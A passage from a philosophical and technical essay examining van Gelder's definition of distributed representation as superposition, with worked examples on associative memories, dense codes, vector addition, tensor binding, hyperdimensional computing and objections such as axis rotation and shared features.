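$$Wx_i = t_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (x_j \cdot x_i)\, t_j,$$

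so each old key now returns its own target plus half of the new one. The output for $x_1$ becomes $(2, 3)$ instead of $(1, 2)$, and the output for $x_2$ becomes $(3, 0)$ instead of $(2, -1)$. The new key returns $(3.5, 2.5)$ instead of $(2, 2)$, because it picks up half of each old target.

LibreTexts illustrates the limit with the Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other and the network settles into the stored pattern closest to its starting state. LibreTexts puts the capacity at roughly 0.18 memories per unit, so a network of 100 units could hold about 18.

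These three kinds of variation do not always go together. In the semi-local code for all sixteen coloured shapes, for example, each unit serves four objects, but no unit serves all sixteen. Anyone reporting a degree of superposition therefore has to say which quantity they mean and which parts and contents they counted.

### Equipotentiality

In his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder lists equipotentiality under its own heading. A representation is equipotential if each part of the resource encodes the whole content. People often confuse equipotentiality with superposition because a hologram has both properties.

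A hologram is made by recording on a photographic plate the interference pattern between light from a scene and a second beam. Light from every point of the scene reaches every region of the plate. If the contents are the points of the scene, each region helps encode all of them, so the plate is fully superposed. It is also equipotential, because a fragment still shows the whole scene, though with less detail and from fewer angles.

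Other cases have only one of the properties. A roll of wallpaper printed with the same notice over and over is equipotential, since any long enough piece carries the whole notice. But the roll has only one content, so nothing is superposed.

The matrix with the original targets is fully superposed, but whether it is equipotential depends on how one divides it. If the parts are its rows, the top row alone returns 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. These are the first entries of the two targets, and the second entries can't be recovered from that row. If the parts are instead the left and right halves, each half carries both associations. With only the first two input units connected, $x_1$ produces $(0.5, 1)$ and $x_2$ produces $(1, -0.5)$, exactly half of each target. The right half gives the same outputs, so each half stores both complete associations at half strength.

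If a network is equipotential, losing a part weakens a content without removing any particular piece of it. Superposition implies only that the damage will affect several contents. For example, destroying the top row of the matrix damages both associations by removing half of each target.

### The argument from standard examples

Van Gelder began his argument for this definition by assuming, as is commonly thought, that distributed representations form a natural kind. If they do, a good definition should identify what they have in common. It should cover the examples everyone treats as standard and exclude most other representations. He argued that superposition meets both requirements.

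The standard examples come from several fields, including the hologram from optics. In his encyclopedia entry, van Gelder describes it as standard in connectionism for the same set of weights to represent many associations between input and output, as the small matrix does. From psychology, he cites Bennet Murdock's 1979 work on memory, in which one distributed pattern represents several items. Van Gelder also counted cases from the brain, though whether a given brain area superposes a given set of contents is an empirical question.

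The criterion also excludes many ordinary representations. Each word in a printed sentence has its own patch of ink, and each customer's records in a filing cabinet have their own folder. Deleting one word or folder removes only the content it holds. The same is true of the parts of the painted portrait, which would have qualified under extendedness.

The final step is to conclude that superposition is what makes these representations distributed. This inference to the best explanation is weaker than the earlier steps, because a property can belong to every member of a group without being what unites them. It also relies on the starting assumption, because if "distributed" covers several unrelated things, a property that most of them share might be a coincidence. Van Gelder later doubted that any such definition would capture the essence of the category.

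Another difficulty is how much superposition the definition should require. If it required full superposition, it would exclude many standard examples, including most networks in which each item uses a different but overlapping group of units. If any overlap is enough, the definition covers those networks but also admits the semi-local code and, as LibreTexts accepts, the feature lists of classical theories. The argument works only if some intermediate degree covers the standard examples and excludes most of the rest.

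### Neither symbols nor pictures

Van Gelder's more controversial claim was that distributed representations are neither symbolic nor pictorial. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, defines "symbolic" by starting from compositional schemes, which build complex representations systematically out of a fixed stock of basic ones. Such a scheme is symbolic if it meets two further conditions. Its basic symbols must be distinct physical patterns that one can reliably tell apart, and it must combine them by concatenation, so that a complex expression literally contains an instance of each of its constituents. The formula "(P&Q)" is symbolic in this sense because one can point to the "P" in it.

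Van Gelder called a scheme merely functionally compositional if it drops the requirement of concatenation but still has general and reliable procedures for building expressions from their constituents and taking them apart again. His example is a language of Gödel numbers. In logic, a Gödel numbering assigns a number to each basic symbol and combines the numbers by using them as powers of successive primes. If the sign for "not" is 3 and "P" is 5, then "not P" is

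$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944.$$

One can always recover the 3 and the 5 by factorising 1944, but neither numeral appears in it. Van Gelder remarked that every printed 5 has a flat top and that nothing in 1944 does. Someone quick at arithmetic might find the factors as easily as other people find a letter in a word, but van Gelder held that this makes no difference, because only the numeral's physical shape, and hence its causal properties, matters.

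Full superposition rules out concatenation because no part of the resource belongs to one constituent alone, which is also why Smolensky's patterns are not classical symbols. In the original matrix, the weight of 1.5 is the sum of 0.5 from association A and 1 from association B, and one cannot find the 0.5 in it, just as one cannot find the 5 in 1944. The network can still recover each association by applying the right key, so the matrix is functionally compositional, at least until overlapping keys make recall unreliable.

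The weak point is van Gelder's own wording, which allows the instance of a constituent to be a "part or feature" of the expression. A feature need not be a separate piece, so a critic can say that the matrix has the feature of producing $(1, 2)$ whenever it receives $x_1$, and that this feature is the instance of association A. One can easily reply that shape decides the matter for ink on paper, but the reply is harder for a set of weights, because the only causal properties that matter to the network are the ways the weights respond to inputs. Van Gelder's best answer is that a response to a key takes a further step of processing. He drew this point from the definition of a physical symbol system given by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the symbolic approach. They described symbol structures as instances of symbols related in some physical way. Van Gelder inferred that the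 instances must already be present, since things that are merely extractable cannot yet stand in physical relations.

A defender of classical theories could also accept the point about weights but say that it concerns only the implementation, and that ordinary symbols still exist at a higher level of description. Van Gelder replied that this concedes too much. Classical theorists explain thinking by the causal effects of symbols inside the machine, and Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that the structure of these symbols must correspond directly to structures in the brain. A theorist who gives up concatenation at the physical level therefore needs another account of how the processing works. Van Gelder summarized the connectionist alternative by saying that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

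Whether such representations are useful is partly an empirical question. Van Gelder's fullest example was Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns to pack a sequence or tree of items into one pattern over a fixed group of units, and to unpack it again. Van Gelder found nothing in the packed patterns that could count as an instance of an item. David Chalmers traced a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to their underestimating how much distributed representations differ from localist ones. In *Representing Aspects of Language*, Port and van Gelder (1991) cite Chalmers's demonstration that a network can transform Pollack's patterns in ways that depend on their structure. They also note that when a network packs too many sequences into the same units, the patterns crowd together and unpacking becomes unreliable. Recall in the matrix likewise became unreliable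 after the third association.

The claim about pictures follows from a similar argument, again reconstructed from the definition. In a picture, each part of the surface represents a part of the scene, and nearby parts represent nearby places. Psychologists who believe in mental images say that they likewise use space on the surface of the brain to represent space in the world. If the parts of a scene are fully superposed, each part of the resource helps represent all of them, so no region of it depicts any one region of the scene. The pattern on a hologram's plate, for example, looks nothing like the scene, although it can produce a more lifelike view than a photograph.

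Both arguments need full or nearly full superposition. The semi-local code is partly superposed if the contents are whole objects, but its units for green and for square are separate, reliably distinguishable parts, much as a classical theorist would want. A low threshold helped the definition cover the standard examples, but representations that only just pass it can still be symbolic. Van Gelder's two conclusions are therefore both true only for heavily superposed representations.

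Van Gelder also took a more moderate view of connectionism as a whole. He and Port denied that any one difference separates connectionist representations from those of traditional AI. They compared schemes along six dimensions, including whether the basic elements are discrete or continuous, whether they are static or change over time, and how they combine. Ways of combining elements range from concatenation to superposition, which they called "superimposition". In between are schemes whose elements remain separate but change according to their neighbours. This view is compatible with the claim that fully superposed representations are not symbolic, but it means a network can be connectionist without using them.

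The philosopher Andy Clark gave superposition a more central place. In *Superpositional connectionism*, a reply to a critic named Marinov, he argued that the essence of connectionism is that a network creates whole systems of distributed representations and superposes them. Distribution, small-scale features and statistical learning are not enough on their own, in his view. He thought the practical difference appears in learning, especially when a network trains on several tasks or takes up a new one after an old one. Adding the third association to the matrix changed the network's answers to both keys it already knew, whereas adding a folder to a filing cabinet leaves the other folders unchanged.

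## Sharing a resource over time and encoding many contents at once

Van Gelder's two descriptions of superposition differ in meaning. In one example from his 1991 survey, which LibreTexts quotes, different items are patterns of activity over the same units, and the units could represent the items one after another. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, a single point represents many contents, so it must represent them all at the same time.

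This gives two readings of the phrase "encodes many contents". On the occasion reading, the same parts of a resource encode different contents at different times. On the simultaneous reading, one state of the resource encodes several contents at once, using the same parts. To write this in symbols, let $S_i(\sigma)$ be the support of content $C_i$ when the resource is in state $\sigma$, and let it be empty if that state does not represent $C_i$. Two contents are superposed on the occasion reading if

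$$S_i(\sigma) \cap S_j(\tau) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for some states } \sigma \text{ and } \tau,$$

and on the simultaneous reading if this is true with $\sigma = \tau$. Whatever passes the simultaneous reading therefore passes the occasion reading too, but the reverse does not follow.

Holding several contents at once is not enough for superposition on either reading. A local code can represent a red circle and a blue square together, but it uses a separate unit for each, so their supports do not overlap.

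### A dense code and a computer register

Thorpe's dense code, which uses four on-off units for sixteen objects, satisfies the occasion reading of Van Gelder's definition, because every unit helps to identify every object. But the code can represent only one object at a time. Suppose 0101 and 0011 stand for two of the objects. The obvious way to represent both is to turn on every unit that is on in either pattern (a logical OR). This gives 0111, which is already the code for a third object.

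No other rule for combining the patterns would do better, because there are 120 pairs of objects and all sixteen patterns already represent single objects. Olah describes the general trade-off. A set of $m$ on-off units has $2^m$ states. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, representing them takes $2^n$ states, so $m$ units can represent at most $m$ such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same units can represent up to $2^m$ items. The dense code reaches this second limit by assigning each state to a different item. Olah calls it "maximal superposition", so he applies the word to a code that counts as superposed only on the occasion reading.

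This code remains ambiguous even if the units can take more than two values. Adding 0101 and 0011 entry by entry gives 0112, but so does adding 0111 and 0001. No one could tell from that state which two objects were present.

The patterns 0101, 0011 and 0111 are 5, 3 and 7 in binary. Read this way, the four units behave like a register, a small store in a computer that holds one number at a time, such as 5 now and 3 a moment later. All four bits help encode each number, because flipping any of them changes the number. The register is therefore fully superposed on the occasion reading. A television screen is too, if its contents are whole pictures, because it uses every pixel for every picture.

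This is a serious problem for the occasion reading. Van Gelder wanted a criterion that would exclude most ordinary representations, and he argued that distributed representations are not symbolic. Registers are standard parts of the digital computers that classical theorists compared the mind to. If a register counts as distributed, either his criterion or his argument about symbols fails.

The simultaneous reading excludes the register, which never holds 5 and 3 together. It also excludes the computer's memory as a whole, which holds many numbers at once but keeps each in its own location. Kanerva (2026) notes in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* that storing a number in a computer's memory replaces whatever was at that location, whereas storing a vector in an associative memory adds it to what is already there.

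Some connectionist networks use their units much as a computer uses a register. Hinton and colleagues considered the simplest distributed way to represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, with "chimpanzee" and "onion" as alternative patterns over the same units. Representing both at once would be difficult. Retrieving John's father would also be difficult, because the network has to keep representing John while it represents his father. Hinton and colleagues therefore proposed separate groups of units for separate roles, with the chimpanzee pattern in the "agent" group and the onion pattern in the "patient" group. Smolensky observed that such groups are registers, and that most connectionist models of structured data relied on them. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It had seven groups of input units, one for the letter to be pronounced and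 six for the letters around it.

### Adding patterns together

A layer of units passes the simultaneous reading if it can hold the sum of several patterns in a form that later units can use. Take four units whose activations can have any value, and let two contents have the patterns

$$a = (1, 1, 1, 1), \qquad b = (1, -1, 1, -1).$$

To represent both, add them entry by entry, which gives $s = (2, 0, 2, 0)$. One can then test for a content by taking the dot product of $s$ with its pattern, that is, by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A later unit whose incoming weights equal the pattern would perform exactly this calculation. With a third pattern, $c = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, the results are

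$$s \cdot a = 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4, \qquad s \cdot b = 2 - 0 + 2 - 0 = 4, \qquad s \cdot c = 2 + 0 - 2 - 0 = 0.$$

Since $a \cdot a$ and $b \cdot b$ are also 4, both contents are present at full strength, and $c$ is absent. Each activation in $s$ is the sum of the corresponding activations in $a$ and $b$, as in $2 = 1 + 1$ and $0 = 1 - 1$. If the first unit fails, the state becomes $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ and both dot products fall to 2, so the damage affects both contents equally.

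This small example has no more capacity than a local code, because four units allow only four orthogonal patterns. If we use those patterns as axes, each content has its own part of the layer, as coffee and tea did in the café network. The layer is therefore superposed only if we divide it into units.

To represent more contents than it has units, a code must use patterns that are only approximately orthogonal. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, review a family of models that compute with very long vectors, often with random entries. A space of $N$ dimensions has only $N$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $N$. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) explain in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations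 in neural networks* that reading a sum with dot products works perfectly for orthogonal patterns, while nearly orthogonal ones add "crosstalk" noise to every result.

With long enough vectors, the noise is easy to tolerate. Suppose each content has a random pattern of 10,000 entries, all 1 or −1, and a state is the sum of ten such patterns. The dot product of the state with one of the ten averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of 300. For a pattern not in the sum, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 316. These values are so far apart that confusing the two cases is practically impossible, even with millions of candidates.

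According to Kanerva, a sum of this kind spreads every item evenly over all the components, and any subset of the components represents the same thing as the whole vector, but less precisely. If half of the 10,000 entries are lost, the dot product for a pattern in the sum averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 212, still far above the dot products for absent patterns. Kanerva calls such representations holographic, and they are at least approximately equipotential in van Gelder's sense.

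Addition alone does not produce this property. The state $s = (2, 0, 2, 0)$ is also a sum, but we cannot tell from its first two units whether it contains $a$ or $c$, because both patterns begin with $(1, 1)$. Kanerva's vectors can still be identified from almost any large fragment because they are long and random, so any two differ in about half of the fragment's entries.

### Smolensky's definition

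The simultaneous reading is too permissive, because it would count any arbitrary code word that stands for a compound content as superposed. In the dense code, for example, the pattern 1011 stands for a green square. If the contents are colours and shapes instead of objects, that single state represents both green and square, and uses all four units for each.

Smolensky gave a definition in 1990 that closes the loophole, although it is a definition of how a network represents conjunctions and not of distribution. As Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, restate it, a representation function $\Psi$ assigns a pattern to each proposition, and it is superpositional if and only if

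$$\Psi\Big(\bigwedge_i p_i\Big) = \sum_i \Psi(p_i).$$

The symbol on the left means "and", so the pattern for "A and B" must be the pattern for A plus the pattern for B. Each content therefore makes the same contribution whatever accompanies it. For example, changing a red square to a green square must alter the activations in the same way as changing a red circle to a green circle. The dense code's patterns are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect them to meet this condition.

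Vector addition resembles "and" in that neither order nor grouping matters, but adding a pattern to itself doubles it, whereas "A and A" means the same as "A". The doubling is useful in some of Smolensky's examples, because a unit's activation then gives the number of represented objects that have a certain property. He also described a version for on-off units in which $1 + 1 = 1$, which is the "or" rule again. This version can give exact retrieval when the network holds only a few items, but he found the mathematics of ordinary addition simpler.

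Sums must also be distinguishable. If $a + b$ equals $c + d$, a network cannot represent "A and B" differently from "C and D", as happened with 0112. Smolensky pointed out that this cannot happen if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But $n$ linearly independent patterns need at least $n$ units, so guaranteeing distinct sums this way takes at least as many units as a local code.

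Smolensky's definition and van Gelder's overlap, but each covers codes that the other doesn't. In a local code, the pattern for two objects is the sum of the patterns for each, but no unit serves both, so the code meets only Smolensky's definition. A code that held several contents over the same units but combined them by some rule other than addition would meet only van Gelder's. Klindt and colleagues, citing van Gelder among others, describe superposition as several features "linearly combined in a shared representational space", which joins Smolensky's linear combination with van Gelder's shared space.

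Klindt and colleagues also tried the definition on a trained vision network. They used GPT-4 to generate images of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together, and recorded the network's activations for each. The sum of the activations for the separate images pointed in nearly the same direction as the activations for the combined image. Photographs of a dog, a cat, and both animals gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$), while sums of the raw pixels showed no such effect ($p \approx 0.88$). The sample is small, and the measure compares the vectors' directions but not their lengths. The test also cannot show that the network shares units between contents, because a network with one unit for elephants and another for pink balls would also pass.

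### Which item went with which

Addition ignores grouping, and this becomes a fault when the grouping carries information. Let the first two of four units encode colour and the last two encode shape. Red is $(1, 1)$ and blue is $(1, -1)$, and likewise a circle is $(1, 1)$ and a square is $(1, -1)$. A red circle is then $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a blue square is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the same two patterns as $a$ and $b$ above, and their sum is $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. But a red square and a blue circle give

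$$(1, 1, 1, -1) + (1, -1, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 2, 0).$$

The dot product of this state with each of the four objects is 4, so all of them appear fully present. Choosing different patterns for the colours and shapes would not distinguish the two scenes, because as long as an object's pattern is the sum of its properties' patterns, both scenes add up to red plus blue plus circle plus square.

This is the same binding problem that occurs in the semi-local code. Kleyko and colleagues call the loss of information the superposition catastrophe. That term sometimes refers to any ambiguous blend of patterns, including cases like 0112. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) uses it in this sense and reports an experiment on networks that must keep several words active at once.

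An ordinary computer avoids the problem by keeping things that belong together in neighbouring memory locations. A network can do much the same with separate groups of units for agent and patient. Another proposal is that units for things that belong together fire in step, while units for different things fire at different moments. Both network solutions give up some of the sharing. Separate groups keep the contents apart in space, and firing in step keeps them apart in time, so at any one moment the network again fits the occasion reading. Kleyko and colleagues also doubt synchrony because structures with several levels would need many time steps and complicated coordination, and because a network cannot directly store a pattern of timing in long-term memory.

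Binding by multiplication keeps the contents together in a single sum. In Smolensky's tensor product method, each object becomes the outer product of its colour and its shape, with one unit for every pair of a colour unit and a shape unit. With the patterns above, the two scenes are

$$\text{red circle + blue square} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

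$$\text{red square + blue circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They are now different, and the colour of the circle can be recovered from either of them. Multiplying each row by the circle's pattern, $(1, 1)$, and adding gives $(2, 2)$ for the first scene, which is twice red, and $(2, -2)$ for the second, which is twice blue. Both objects contributed to all four units, so the representation is still fully superposed by the storage test.

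The superposition catastrophe can recur when whole strings are superposed, even if each letter is bound to its position. Smolensky considers the two-letter strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*. A single string is unambiguous, but *ax* and *by* together contain the same four bindings as *bx* and *ay* together, so the two sums are equal no matter which patterns represent the bindings. A network that has to hold two strings at once needs a further binding to mark which letters belong to the same string.

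Tensor products also grow quickly. Ten colour units and ten shape units need a hundred binding units, and binding the result to something else multiplies the number again. The models that Kleyko and colleagues survey avoid this by using operations that leave the length of the vector unchanged. Kanerva represents "the variable $x$ has the value $a$" by multiplying two vectors of 1s and −1s entry by entry, $P = X * A$. Multiplying $P$ by $X$ again recovers the value, because every entry of $X * X$ is 1:

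$$X * P = X * (X * A) = (X * X) * A = A.$$

If $P$ is one of several bindings in a sum, the result is $A$ plus noise from the other bindings, and the network has to remove that noise by finding the closest stored pattern.

Order can be encoded by shuffling a vector's entries in a fixed way, once for each step in a sequence. Frady and colleagues calculated how reliably a network can then recover the items. For a string of $M$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$, stored as a sum of vectors with $N$ random entries of 1 or −1, the probability of identifying the symbol at a given position is approximately

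$$p \approx \left[\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{2M}}\right)\right]^{D-1},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. The approximation is good when errors are rare. With 1,000 entries and 27 symbols (the letters and a space), it gives about 99.99% for a string of 25 symbols and 98% for a string of 50. Frady and colleagues put the most that such sums can hold at about half a bit per unit, and training a network to choose its own patterns did not improve on this.

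A sum of vectors can still be useful when it contains far too many items to recover one by one. Kanerva describes an experiment with about a million bytes of text in each of 21 European languages. The program gave each letter a random vector of 10,000 entries, made a vector for every sequence of three letters by shuffling and multiplying, and added these up into one profile for each language. There are $27^3 = 19{,}683$ possible three-letter sequences, almost twice as many as the entries in a profile. The program then compared 21,000 test sentences with the profiles and identified the language of 97.3% of them. Most of its mistakes confused languages of the same family.

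### Why weights pass more easily than activations

A layer's activations count as superposed under the simultaneous reading only if the network has several contents to represent at once, it combines their patterns instead of replacing one with another, and later units can tell the results apart. Many networks don't meet the first condition, because they receive one input at a time and each new input overwrites the activations from the previous one.

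A network's weights encode all the associations it has learned at the same time, rather than one after another, because the next input might require any of them. The matrix that stored two associations in eight weights encoded both regardless of which key arrived, or whether any key arrived at all.

Weights are also less prone to the superposition catastrophe. The rule that stored the two associations summed outer products of targets and keys, the same arithmetic as Smolensky's binding of colours to shapes. Each association in the weights is therefore already a bound pair. Adding more may cause crosstalk, but it does not erase which target belongs to which key.

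Weights do not always superpose the contents they encode. In the small matrix, for example, they did not when each association had its own row. Activations can also superpose contents, as they do in Kanerva's vectors and Murdock's model of memory.

The choice of reading determines which of van Gelder's own examples count as superposed. The occasion reading includes both network examples from his 1991 survey, the patterns that share a set of units and the associations that share a set of weights, but it also includes the register. The simultaneous reading excludes the register and keeps the weights, but it also excludes an ordinary layer that represents one item at a time. A network with such a layer can still be called distributed because of its weights. When it generalises from chimpanzees to gorillas, the two animals' patterns need never be active together, because the change is in connections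 that both patterns use.

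## Objections to the definition

### Features that several concepts share

LibreTexts objects that van Gelder's superposition criterion does not separate connectionist representations from classical ones, because many concepts can share a feature in classical semantic networks and feature lists, just as they can share microfeatures in a connectionist network. Its connectionist example is a network that McClelland and Rumelhart described in 1988, in which most units stand for features and a concept is a set of features.

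Suppose a semantic network has one node for "canary" and one for "robin", and both link to a node for "has wings". If the nodes for a bird's properties help to represent the bird, the supports of "canary" and "robin" overlap, and the two concepts are superposed. But semantic networks are among the most classical representations. This matters because van Gelder also claimed that distributed representations cannot be symbolic.

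Van Gelder's best reply is that the "has wings" node means "has wings" whichever bird it describes, so the two concepts share a constituent, just as the sentences "Mary slept" and "Mary left" share a word. By contrast, the top-left weight in the associative memory, 1.5, helps to store both associations but doesn't stand for anything they have in common. On this reply, two contents are superposed only if they share a part that has no constant content explaining its role in representing each of them.

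In *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991) drew a related contrast between classical programs and trained networks. A classical program stores a symbol such as "waiter" in the same form in every sentence, and it would run equally well if "xyz" replaced "waiter" throughout. In a trained network, the pattern for an item can vary a little with its context, and replacing it with an arbitrary pattern would produce very different results. A single unit can also play different roles depending on which pattern is active.

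The reply covers microfeatures if each microfeature has its own unit. In Hinton and colleagues' example of the chimpanzee and the gorilla, the units for apes in general stand for the same thing in both patterns, so the patterns share a constituent and are not superposed. The same is true of the 1988 network. Van Gelder's definition would then exclude some examples that connectionists usually count as distributed, although he wanted it to cover nearly all the standard ones.

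Olah's distinction between composition and superposition makes this loss easier to accept. In composition, a network represents an object through several independent features. Olah thinks this is often what people in machine learning mean by "distributed representation". His example is a 2013 finding that language models' word vectors have separate directions for properties such as gender and plurality. Composition explains why a network generalises from one item to similar ones, while superposition explains how it can represent more features than it has units. According to Olah, people often credit distributed representations with both benefits, though a network usually has to give up some of one to gain more of the other. If he is right, a definition that excludes shared microfeatures correctly separates superposition from composition.

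A harder problem for the reply is that almost any unit can be given a constant content if we invent one. In the semi-distributed code for coloured shapes, unit B is on for every colour except blue, so we could say that it always means "not blue". Unit A would then mean "not red" and unit C "not green". On this description, green and red share the constituent "not blue", and nothing is superposed.

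The same move works for a coarse code, in which each unit could mean "the dot is somewhere in this field". It also works for BoltzCONS, a system by David Touretzky that Blank and colleagues describe. BoltzCONS stores data structures called trees over many units. Each unit responds to a random subset of all possible trees, so one could say that it always means "one of these trees". If invented contents like these count, van Gelder's reply excludes the semantic network but also almost every on-off code he wanted to keep.

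He could limit the reply to contents that the system uses. "Not blue" is a real content of unit B if some later unit responds to B alone, for example by triggering a behaviour that suits every colour but blue. If later units always depend on A, B and C together, calling B "not blue" explains nothing about the network. The shared ape units in the chimpanzee example have a content of their own, because what the network learns about apes in general depends on their connections. In a trained network whose units nobody has labelled, one would have to examine the connections to find out whether a unit has its own content.

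### Rotating the axes

Take a layer with two units and two features, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the strengths of the features. At first each feature has its own unit, so the activations are $h_1 = f_1$ and $h_2 = f_2$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives

$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each unit now carries both features at once. By van Gelder's definition, a layer with no superposition has become fully superposed, even on the simultaneous reading.

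But the features still do not interfere. A later unit can recover each one exactly, because

$$f_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Rotating a layer's activations and the weights into the next layer in the same way leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Rotating back restores the original layer. Such a change seems unlikely to turn one fundamental kind of representation into another.

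The effect of damage is one reason to treat the units as the real parts of the layer. Before the rotation, deleting a unit removes one feature and leaves the other unchanged. After the rotation, if only the first feature is present, at strength 1, both activations are about 0.71. Deleting the first unit leaves $(0, 0.71)$, and the formulas above then give 0.5 for each feature, even though the second was absent. If both features are present at strength 1, the activations are $(0, 1.41)$, so deleting the first unit changes nothing and deleting the second erases both features.

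An experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) shows how units can matter in this way. As LibreTexts recounts it, they trained a network with 16 hidden units, which are units between the input and the output, on a logic problem. They worked out how local each hidden unit's function was, then tested the network with one hidden unit missing at a time. The loss was more severe and specific when the missing unit was more local, so for this network at least, a division into units predicted the effects of damage. They were responding to Martha Farah, who had shown that damaged connectionist networks can lose one ability and keep others, much as some patients with brain injuries do, and had concluded that such a loss is not evidence of a localised function. Medler and colleagues replied that she had assumed the networks were distributed throughout, when some of their units might be local.

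Units can also matter for what a network computes. Suppose each unit replaces any negative activation with zero, as units in many modern networks do. Before the rotation, the second feature alone gives $(0, 1)$, which this step leaves unchanged. After the rotation it gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which becomes $(0, 0.71)$, and the formulas again give 0.5 for each feature. The rotation now changes the result because the network applies this step to each unit separately. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that the network's own operations distinguish one set of axes from the others.

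On-off units also have a privileged basis. Rotating by 45 degrees would require activations such as 0.71, which an on-off unit cannot take, and Olah notes that networks of on-off units cannot show this trivial kind of distribution. The long vectors in Kanerva's models are similar, because the operations that bind two vectors work on each entry separately. Kanerva compares each coordinate to a simple computer, all "computing the same thing but at exceedingly low precision".

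This answer fits a general requirement for theories of representation from Shea's (2003) *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. Shea argued that philosophers, influenced by the classical computer, had taken for granted which items in a system carry content and asked only what those items mean. In a network, it is unclear how to divide the mechanism into such items. Shea held that a useful division must correspond to causal processes inside the mechanism. Units meet this requirement if the network processes them separately, or if the aim is to explain damage that affects them separately.

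Shea proposed that the items with content in a connectionist network are clusters of points in activation space. This could seem to rule out superposition, because if each content has its own cluster, no two contents share one, even in a dense code. Van Gelder can answer that a cluster is a set of states, not a part of the medium. His definition concerns the units those states use, and two separate clusters can use all the same units.

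The requirement has an awkward result for the associative memory with eight weights. Its units only add up their inputs, so nothing in its processing favours one set of axes. If the new input axes point along the four orthogonal keys, the matrix becomes

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column now stores only association A, and the second stores only association B. The original matrix was fully superposed only when divided into individual connections. That division is useful for working out what happens when a connection breaks, but someone interested only in what the memory computes has no reason to use it.

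One way to avoid the problem is to count only sharing that no change of axes can remove. For example, three features in a layer with two units cannot each have their own axis, whichever way the axes point. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses "superposition" in this sense, to mean that a layer with $n$ dimensions represents many more than $n$ features. Rotation changes neither number. The semi-distributed code passes this test because it represents four colours with three units, but the memory with two associations fails it.

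Another way is to define superposition without mentioning parts of the network, as Smolensky did. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) likewise requires only that the concepts' contributions to the network's state add together. Rotating the axes rotates every contribution in the same way, so it does not change whether the definition is met. But this definition does not require the concepts to share units. Van Gelder's idea was that contents share a resource, so he needs a way to divide the resource and a reason for choosing it.

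### How many contents does a state have?

Whether a code counts as superposed under the definition also depends on what one treats as the contents. In the local code for coloured shapes, each of the sixteen objects has its own unit, so no two objects are superposed. If the contents are instead colours and shapes, four units help to represent green, four help to represent square, and the green-square unit belongs to both groups. Green and square then share one of the seven units that represent them, so the standard example of a local code is partly superposed.

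*Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) claims that almost all representations have both localist and distributed aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers. The commentary also argues that a brain can detect a feature very efficiently in noisy data if the representation is localist for that feature, and that a distributed representation needs more neurons to do as well. The choice of contents is therefore not arbitrary, since it matters in practice which features have their own neurons, even though those neurons are shared when one considers other features.

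Compound contents raise a further problem for van Gelder's definition. Suppose a red flag on a beach means "the current is strong and there is no lifeguard". If that counts as two contents, the whole flag encodes both at once and is fully superposed under the definition, even though nobody would call it a distributed representation.

The reply that the flag has only one content, which happens to contain the word "and", does not work for numbers. A computer can store two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, as the single number $2^a \times 3^b$, a small version of the Gödel numbering that van Gelder used as an example. If $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the stored number is 72. A program recovers $a$ by counting how many times it can divide the stored number by 2, and $b$ by counting how many times it can divide it by 3.

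In binary, 72 is 1001000. Flipping a bit adds or subtracts a power of two. Since 72 is a multiple of 3 and no power of two is, the result is never a multiple of 3, and the program recovers $b = 0$, so all seven bits help encode $b$. The value of $a$ is the number of zeros at the end, so flipping any of the three leftmost bits leaves it unchanged. Only the other four bits help encode $a$, so the superposition is partial.

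The superposition becomes full if the computer uses 3 and 5 instead. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the stored number is $3^2 \times 5 = 45$, or 101101 in binary. Flipping one of its six bits gives 44, 47, 41, 37, 61 or 13. None of these is a multiple of 3 or 5, so every flip destroys both contents. A register holds only one number at a time, but that number can encode two others, as it does here, and the register is then fully superposed even on the simultaneous reading.

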